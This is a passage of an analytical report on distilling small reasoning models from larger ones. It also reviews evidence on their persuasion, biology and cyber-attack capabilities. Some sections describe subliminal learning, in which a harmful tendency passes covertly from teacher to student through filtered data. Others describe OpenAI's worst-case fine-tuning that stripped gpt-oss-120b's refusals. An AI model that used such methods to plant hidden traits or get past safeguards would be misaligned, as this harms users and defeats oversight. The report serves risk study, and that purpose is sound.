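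| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student solves about two fewer problems in thirty than its teacher, R1. It falls further behind on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, where guessing would earn 25 percent. The 32-billion-parameter student retains about 80 percent of R1's margin over guessing, the 7-billion-parameter student about half, and the smallest student about a fifth. The smallest student easily beats GPT-4o at mathematics but loses to it at science, and each wins one of the two programming tests.

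Size does not explain all of these differences. DeepSeek built the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialized for mathematics, which probably raised their AIME scores. The 70-billion-parameter student, built on a Llama model, does no better on AIME than the Qwen student half its size.

The students also improved at subjects that the training set barely covered. Epoch AI lists a GPQA Diamond score of 26 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, about what guessing would produce, while the student that DeepSeek built on the same model scored 49 percent. Distillation raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 47 to 62 percent. The before and after scores come from different evaluators, so the gains are approximate, but they are too large to dismiss. Science questions made up only a small part of the 800,000 samples, and the whole set contained about 4.3 billion tokens,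 compared with the 18 trillion that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5. The students can hardly have learned much new physics or chemistry from it. More likely, they already had the knowledge and learned from R1 how to use it by working in steps, checking the result and going back when something failed.

### The teacher has to come first

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could acquire the same skill without a teacher. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the correct answer. DeepSeek had trained R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, this way. A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* reports applying the method to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts.

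| Training method for Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning worked less well on smaller models. In DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. A later attempt with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024. The distilled model of that size scored 55.5 percent, though it had a newer base model.

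Distillation is a cheap way to make a capable small model only after someone has trained a large one. Training R1, including its base model, cost several million dollars, whereas fine-tuning a student model cost a few thousand. Distillation can spread an ability that a leading developer has already achieved, but DeepSeek concludes that going further may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. This supports the case for compute thresholds insofar as new dangers should appear first in large models. However, a single release can give everyone a teacher model. R1's weights are public under a license that permits distillation, so nobody can now withdraw it as a teacher.

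DeepSeek's experiment tested only one training method, on mathematics, programming and science problems, so it doesn't prove that small models always need a teacher. Training methods have also improved since. Two months after R1, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which is the same size as DeepSeek's distilled model but was trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists QwQ-32B at 48 on Artificial Analysis's composite index, against 41 for the distilled model, although it scores slightly lower on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba has not published its full training method, so the initial training data may have included other models' answers.

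### When distillation beats ordinary training

Developers also distill during pre-training, by having the student match a teacher's probabilities on billions of tokens of ordinary text. Google did this for some of its Gemma models. Busbridge and colleagues, who worked at Apple and the University of Oxford, measured when it pays. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss on real text:

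L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and teacher, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens used to distill it. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1 percent.

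The first term means that a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher exactly. The second term is how far a real student falls short of its teacher, which shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T, so a small, well-trained teacher works as well as a large one with the same loss.

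The factor g produces the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. As the teacher improves, L_T falls, but g rises because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The gap appears once the rise in g outweighs the fall in L_T. That point depends on how well the student could have learned by itself, which the ratio of L_T to L̃_S reflects.

Distillation produces a better student than ordinary training under two conditions. The teacher must already exist or have uses beyond this one student, and the compute used to train the student must stay below a limit that rises with the student's size. Above that limit, ordinary training catches up because a model learns everything its size allows from enough plain text. If a developer trains a teacher for only one student and counts the compute used for both, ordinary training always produces the better student.

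This weakens the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, in which a developer trains a teacher above a legal threshold only to sell its student. By this measure, the developer would waste compute compared with spending it all on the small model directly, but the small model would then exceed the threshold. The scheme therefore makes sense only for a developer who will pay for extra compute to escape the law. In contrast, a company that already sells a large model can distill small ones from it for little more than the cost of running both. Most distilled models are likely to come from such companies and from outsiders who use their models.

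The formula describes loss on ordinary web text, and Busbridge and colleagues did not study reasoning models. Having a teacher may be a larger advantage for those models, because web text contains few examples of someone working through a hard problem for thousands of words, with the false starts left in. A teacher can produce such examples on demand, so training on more web text is a poor substitute.

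### Small reasoning models since R1

Eleven days after DeepSeek released its students, a group led from Stanford published s1-32B. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took the equivalent of about seven hours on one H100 chip, which would cost less than $20 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes for its own chips. Epoch AI lists s1-32B at 59.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, close to the score of the student that DeepSeek trained on 800 times as many samples. A thousand examples probably can't teach a model much science, so this result supports the view that distillation mostly brings out what the model already learned in pre-training.

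Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model released in April 2025, on more than a million answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft says the training took two and a half days on 32 H100 chips. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version with additional reinforcement learning, scored 68.9 on GPQA Diamond, almost level with R1. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into Qwen3-8B. The resulting model matched the 32-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had distilled in January, with a quarter of the parameters.

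The Chinese social-media company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B in November 2025. Weibo reports spending $7,800 on the model, not counting the cost of the base model. It also reports a score of 80.3 on the AIME 2024 math test, slightly above R1's, but the model scored 46.7 on the GPQA Diamond science test.

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond (%) | Reported training beyond the base model |
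|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 32 billion | 62.1 | Cost not published |
| s1-32B | January 2025 | 32 billion | 59.6 | About 7 H100-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | April 2025 | 14 billion | 68.9 | About 1,900 H100-hours for the fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61.0 | Cost not published |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | November 2025 | 1.5 billion | 46.7 | $7,800 |
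| Qwen3.5-9B | Early 2026 | 9.65 billion | 81.7 | Cost not published |

The last row comes from Buntz (2026), *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive*. Little more than a year after R1, a model with about one-seventieth as many parameters scored ten points higher on the same science questions.

Alibaba released its next small model, Qwen3.6-27B, in April 2026. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that, by Alibaba's figures, it scored 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software. A 397-billion-parameter model of the previous generation scored 76.2, and R1 scored 49.2. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, was among the strongest small open models of late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives its compressed size as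 about 17 gigabytes, small enough for a high-end gaming card. Inkling 2 Mini, a rival 26-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines, narrowly beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026). Neither company appears to have published what these models cost to train.

It is unclear how much of this progress comes from distillation. Phi-4-reasoning and DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model were clearly distilled from larger models, but there is little public evidence either way for the later Qwen models. When Buntz asked Qwen3.5-9B who had made it, its output named Google in one interface and, correctly, Alibaba in another. Training on Gemini's answers could cause this mistake, but so could training on ordinary web pages containing text from other companies' models. The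 recent models are therefore stronger evidence that small models have become capable than that distillation is the reason.

### Factual knowledge

A model can store facts only in its parameters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how much each could reproduce. At that rate, R1 could store about 170 gigabytes of facts, its 32-billion-parameter student 8 gigabytes, and its smallest student less than half a gigabyte. The estimate assumes that each fact appeared about a thousand times in training. For facts that appeared only a hundred times, capacity was about half as much.

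R1 activates 37 billion parameters for each token, so it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as its 32-billion-parameter student. But it can store information in all 671 billion of its parameters, about twenty times as many as the student has. This may be why the student comes closer to R1 in mathematics, where a few methods solve many problems, than in science.

SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, tests recall more directly. DeepSeek gives no SimpleQA scores for its students, but *DeepSeek-R1* compares two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and the smaller o1-mini. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 79.2 and o1-mini 63.6. On SimpleQA, o1 scored 47.0 and o1-mini 7.0. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, and they may differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the storage argument but does not settle it.

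A search engine can make up for some of the knowledge a small model lacks. DeepSeek expects that web access would raise even R1's score on GPQA Diamond. A user who can find the right documents can give them to a small model, which then only needs to understand them. This helps less when the user doesn't know what to look for, or when the knowledge isn't written down anywhere.

### Long tasks with tools

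Many useful and harmful tasks take dozens of steps, in which a model runs a program, reads the output and decides what to do next. Small differences in reliability at each step compound. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes a hundred-step task 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it finishes 13 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's student models had little training for such work, because most of their 800,000 samples were single questions with single answers. DeepSeek says this may limit even R1 in longer conversations. Later small models have had more suitable training. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, Alibaba reports scores of 59.3 for Qwen3.6-27B and 52.5 for its 397-billion-parameter predecessor. If these scores hold up, small models are not at a great disadvantage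 in this kind of work, at least compared with a large model one generation older.

The independent evidence is weaker and less favorable. Botmonster Tech reports that in the first outside test of Inkling 2 Mini on real programming work, the model read the code and then finished without editing any files. It ranked below Qwen3.8-27B in that test, despite leading on most of the published benchmarks. One test reported on a technology blog is weak evidence, but a benchmark of short questions would miss a failure to carry out the last step.

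### Very small students and tuned benchmarks

The capacity gap suggests that the smallest students should struggle most with the strongest teachers, and experiments with reasoning models support this. Yuetai Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that students with about 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short solutions, or from a weaker teacher, than from a strong model's long chains of reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* found a similar weakness in students below about 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student fits this pattern, with a score of 33.8 on GPQA Diamond.

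VibeThinker is a partial exception. It has the same number of parameters and the same base model, yet it matched R1 on AIME, so the right training can make a very small model excellent at competition mathematics. It scored 25 points below R1 on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that its excellence is narrow. A narrow model could still be a proliferation concern if somebody trained it for a harmful specialty, but VibeThinker's mathematics score doesn't show that this would work, because mathematics offers unlimited practice problems with answers that a computer can check.

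Narrowness also makes benchmark scores harder to trust. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the models may be further behind in real use than their scores suggest. Test questions also leak into training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data because they overlapped with test questions, but it acknowledges that its filter cannot catch paraphrases. R1 solved 75 percent of the problems in AIME 2025, which took place after its release, so leakage cannot explain much of its 79.8 percent score on the 2024 problems. DeepSeek published no such check for the models distilled from R1. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks on which Alibaba's small models look strongest, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had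 seen some of its problems in training.

Even an honestly reported score can vary with how the evaluator runs the test. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists 48 percent and DeepSeek reports 59.1 percent. A gap of a few points between two small models, or between a student and its teacher, therefore means little unless the same evaluator tested both.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

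Student models can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach them. Alex Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers. A student then trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. The student names cats more often than it did before training when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that a tendency to give harmful answers could pass to a student in the same way.

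Cloud and colleagues originally found transfer only when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and they gave a mathematical reason. If the two start with identical weights, training the student to imitate any output of the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, which also affects behavior unrelated to that output. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, likewise found no transfer between a Qwen and an OLMo model in either direction.

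Tang and colleagues have since shown that the condition is not absolute. They worked mostly with Pythia, small research models with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students that trained on numbers acquired a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 percent did, with a median rise of less than one point. In these mismatched pairs, the strongest cases came after training so long that it damaged the student's command of language.

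In on-policy distillation, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a base model. The teacher's preference for an animal passed to a different model in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, even though no mention of the animal remained in the text.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. In their experiments it appeared only when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the student's weights, and not when they trained all the weights. It was also weaker when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights, but in a model with about one-fortieth as many parameters. It is not yet known which result applies to commercial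 distillation.

R1's students should be fairly safe from the original form of the effect, because they trained on written text and started from Qwen and Llama models, while R1 started from DeepSeek's own base model. However, the text was prose, which can carry more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between different model families through prose that the experimenters had filtered. Developers who distill small models from a large one in the same family using its probabilities have the most reason to worry, because they could not find out what else the student had learned by reading the training text.

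## Which dangerous capabilities small models have shown

The third step of the proliferation argument is that the capabilities a student model keeps include dangerous ones. How far this is true depends on the domain. Models with about 7 billion parameters can write short political messages that are roughly as persuasive as those of far larger models. Models with 20 to 32 billion parameters can recognize a serious software flaw when shown the relevant code, which is much easier than finding the flaw without that help. In biology, where the potential harm is greatest, the direct evidence on small models comes mostly from multiple-choice tests.

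### What would count as evidence

A high score in competition mathematics, such as VibeThinker-1.5B's, shows that a model can follow a long chain of reasoning, which some harmful tasks require. But mathematics competitions don't test the knowledge of laboratory practice needed to grow a virus, or the ability to carry out the many steps with real tools needed to break into a company's network.

Tests in the harmful domain itself, such as virology questions or puzzles from hacking contests, are more informative. They are easy to repeat, so researchers can compare many models. But most use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and they measure what the model can do by itself, not what a person can do with its help. Trials with human users measure how much the model helps, often called uplift, by giving some people a model and others only the usual tools. These trials are slow and expensive,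 so by the time researchers publish one, developers have usually released better models.

Open-weight models also need to be tested after hostile fine-tuning, because anyone can retrain them once they are released. A model that refuses a harmful question, or answers it badly, may give a more useful answer after such training, so testing only the released version can understate the danger.

### Persuasion

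The best evidence on model size comes from experiments on political opinion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write messages of 150 to 250 words supporting positions on ten American political issues. They had 25,982 American adults read a message by a model, a message by a human, or nothing, and then rate how far they agreed with the position. The researchers used the same instruction-following data for every open model they trained, so that differences in fine-tuning would not distort the comparison.

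A model of average size in the sample moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

gain in persuasion = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

Under the study's formula, a tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 points of persuasive effect, whether from 7 to 70 billion parameters or from 70 to 700 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading commercial models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, though this doesn't show that the three were equally persuasive. The researchers assumed that the commercial models had at least 300 billion parameters, and the formula predicts that a model of that size would lead a 7-billion-parameter model by almost 5 points. Qwen1.5-7B was either unusually persuasive for its size or scored somewhat high by chance.

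Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they more reliably did what the researchers asked. Some small models wrote incoherent text, wandered off topic or failed to argue for the assigned position. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, much of the gap measured in 2024 has probably closed, because small models now write coherent text on demand.

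In Hackenburg's 2024 experiment, none of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. Puri cites Hackenburg's work as evidence that 7-billion-parameter models were more persuasive than a human control group, but the control group in that experiment read no message. A small model lets a propagandist produce a very large number of messages at little cost, each about as persuasive as one a person could write.

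In later experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed written message, and between 36 and 42 percent of its effect remained a month later. Ten times more training compute added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so post-training can matter more than scale.

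The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more persuasive. Fine-tuning it on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment produced no significant improvement. This method is close to distillation, since models had written one side of each conversation. In a second method, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a separate model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the average shift in opinion from about 6 points to 9, making Llama 3.1 8B at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

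However, the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with people, so the whole system would not run on a home computer, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who abused it. Whether a small model could choose the replies equally well is an open question. It matters because a propagandist with such a model could run the whole system privately.

In experiments, models were more persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. A small model's limited store of facts may therefore be less of a handicap in persuasion than in science, although the experiments don't show that false claims persuade as well as true ones. However, the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which the compact Claude Instant 1.2 changed opinions much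 less than newer Claude models did, and another in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at adjusting how persuasive its language was.

For fraud, Puri cites experiments with image and voice generators far smaller than any of these language models. People correctly identified fake images from StyleGAN2, which has fewer than a billion parameters, only about 60 percent of the time. They also detected only about 60 percent of the synthetic speech in a collection that included output from a model with fewer than 10 million parameters. Criminals do not need distillation to make either, and compute thresholds have always been set far above models of this size. His evidence on fraudulent email is less direct. The experiments he cites used Claude 3.5, and he infers that small open models could do the same because several have overtaken it on Chatbot Arena. That site ranks models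 by visitors' votes for the better of two replies, which don't measure skill at deception.

The third step of the argument holds for short political messages. It holds less firmly for conversation, where an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o only with GPT-4o's help. Neither experiment shows serious harm, because the participants had agreed to take part, whereas a propagandist must first get people's attention.

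### Biology

Small models can answer many questions about dangerous biology. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge that might precede work on biological, chemical or cyber weapons. On the biology questions, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr scored about 64 percent, the 34-billion-parameter Yi about 75 percent and GPT-4 about 82 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so Zephyr beat chance by about two-thirds as much as GPT-4 did, and Yi by nearly nine-tenths as much. These models are now old, and a model that can pick the correct answer from four may be unable to produce it unaided or guide someone through an experiment.

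OpenAI has published a far more demanding test, though of a larger model. In August 2025 it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained the model to stop refusing requests and then to perform as well as possible on biology tasks with a web browser.

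The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four further tests and found it about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's updated R1 with web access.

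OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group concluded the retrained gpt-oss-120b was also below it. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, so SecureBio's results are an important check. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's potential because they had limited training data and simple tools.

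"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" argues that releasing gpt-oss added little marginal risk, since another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests as gpt-oss did before retraining. But it also warns that this comparison can mislead. If every developer compares a new model only with the last one, open models can become dangerous through a series of small increases, none of which looks large on its own. Developers therefore need to consider absolute risk as well.

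The study did not test gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Wallace and colleagues chose the larger gpt-oss-120b because it was more capable, so the same treatment would probably have produced a weaker result with the smaller model. That inference is less useful for newer models, because Qwen3.5-9B does about as well as gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond with less than a tenth of the parameters. Qwen3.5-9B may have stored much less specialized biology, given its size, but no developer appears to have published a comparable worst-case study of a model with 40 billion parameters or fewer. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

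None of these tests involves laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that does. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

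The main outcome was completing a core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

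The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the language-model group to complete the sequence. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers combined all five tasks after the fact and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

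The trial included no small models, but its result makes it unlikely that a small model of mid-2025 could have given novices more than a modest advantage. If the large models helped so little because their answers were wrong or incomplete, smaller ones would probably have helped even less. The large models did make such errors in molecular cloning, where they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. If the participants lacked manual skill or didn't know what to ask, smaller models would have left them with the same problem.

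The trial is a weaker guide to the small models of late 2026, some of which match mid-2025 frontier models on science benchmarks. If they are equally helpful in a laboratory, the estimate of 1.4 would roughly apply to them. Even a modest benefit could matter if it is available to everyone. Users have also had another year to learn how to prompt a model, and trained scientists may benefit more than novices because they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

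Small models can state some of the facts relevant to producing a biological threat, but no published study has tested whether they help people produce one.

### Cyber attack

Wallace and colleagues also retrained gpt-oss-120b for hacking, with much less success. They tested it on contest puzzles and on five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps. The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score was still below o3's. No model they tested, including o3, broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. They estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching published code, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

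Most of the failures of the 120-billion-parameter model from 2025 had little to do with security knowledge. It managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Small models have since improved at this kind of work. Qwen3.6-27B's reported result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggests that the older model's weaknesses are a poor guide to what a 27-billion-parameter model could do a year later. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers ordinary computer work, so a simulated attack would be a better test.

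Small models score close to large ones on written cybersecurity tests. On the WMDP benchmark's cyber questions, Zephyr-7B scored about 44 percent, Yi-34B about 50 percent and GPT-4 about 55 percent. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, matched or beat frontier models across a range of security benchmarks. The 20-billion-parameter model came first and the 4-billion-parameter model second at matching vulnerability reports with the underlying type of weakness. That task is useful to defenders, but it is mostly classification, so the result is weak evidence that a small model could carry out an attack.

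In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The strongest claim about small models and hacking came within days, when Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap, open models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells AI security systems built around whichever models suit the task, and his conclusion that a security product's advantage lies in "the system, not the model" is also his company's sales pitch. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting Mythos as exceptional.

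Fort took flaws that Anthropic had described, isolated the relevant code and asked other models to assess it. All eight models he tried found a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The models differed widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He also showed them harmless code that looked dangerous. After an outside critic pointed out that one model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, he ran that test three times on several models.

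Fort classifies models as small partly by how few parameters they use for each token. This section goes by total parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model has to hold all of them in memory, so gpt-oss-120b does not count as small here. The table gives Fort's results for the three models known to have 40 billion parameters or fewer, with gpt-oss-120b for comparison.

| Model | Total parameters | Found FreeBSD flaw | Fort's grade on OpenBSD flaw | Recognized harmless code | Recognized repaired code |
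|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | Yes | C | Yes | 0 of 3 runs |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Yes | B+ | No | Not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Yes | F | Yes | 2 of 3 runs |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | Yes | A+ | No | 3 of 3 runs |

None of the three small models fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and Qwen3 32B called the code secure. The results on repaired code weaken the claim more. On the FreeBSD code, gpt-oss-20b reported a flaw in all six runs, including the three on repaired code. A model that calls all code dangerous will find every flaw, but it will also produce many false reports. If a program has 10,000 functions, only one of them flawed, and a model wrongly flags a third of the others, its user receives more than 3,300 reports, at most one of them real. Fort replies that a well-designed system around the model can filter out such errors. That may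 be right, and such a system would help attackers as well as defenders, but the small model would then be only one part of it.

Fort did not ask the models to find the flaws in a complete operating system, and he acknowledges that his questions probably encouraged them to look for flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, treats these hints as the main weakness of the test. The accompanying discussion cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep in which even frontier models missed the flaws when searching without hints. Fort also asked the models whether an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them about the system's defenses. They outlined plausible attacks, but none proposed Mythos's solution to the main technical obstacle, and Fort did not test whether the attacks would work.

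Other evidence from the same debate doesn't test small models on their own. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication, in which Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both large closed models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE discovered six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used software tool, while Mythos Preview found one. AISLE's system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this result supports Fort's point about well-designed systems but doesn't show what a small model could do.

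Small models can recognize some serious security flaws in code that a person or program has already singled out. Published evidence does not yet show that they can find flaws in a large body of code or carry out a cyber attack from start to finish.

### How an attack might arise

An attacker using AI would not necessarily choose a small model. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), an analysis for Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues considered how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to the first major attack, and made nine falsifiable predictions. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper, who also co-wrote the compute accounting proposals discussed earlier, explains that they count a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50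 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Some frontier AI laws use the same figures to define a critical incident.

Casper expects the model involved to be either a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model or one with open weights. He estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months, so he thinks one might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models of 2026, by around Christmas. Neither his expectation nor his estimate is specific to small models, and the most capable open models are usually far too large for a home computer. An attacker could rent the hardware to run one, but a small model costs less and is more private, though it is usually less capable.

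He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major incident has occurred. He mentions an attack in India in which people consulted models about making poisons such as ricin, but doesn't say which models they used or how much the answers helped. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is more skeptical, arguing that many of the expected threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Small open models are cheap and accessible, but their reliability is much more doubtful, and an attacker without expertise would have trouble telling when one was wrong.

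## What small models cost to run and how far they trail the frontier

R1's 32-billion-parameter student runs on a single gaming card, and the electricity for a typical answer costs about a tenth of a cent. R1 itself needs a data-center server or a very expensive desktop computer. The students are therefore cheap to run, which is the fourth step of the proliferation argument, although failed attempts cancel much of the saving for the smallest ones. The best models that fit on one card match what the best models of any size could do roughly 6 to 12 months earlier, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

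### Fitting a model into memory

To answer at a useful speed, a graphics card needs to hold all of a model's weights in its own memory. The space they take is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

DeepSeek published R1's weights mostly at 8 bits each and its students' weights at 16.

| Model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
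| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
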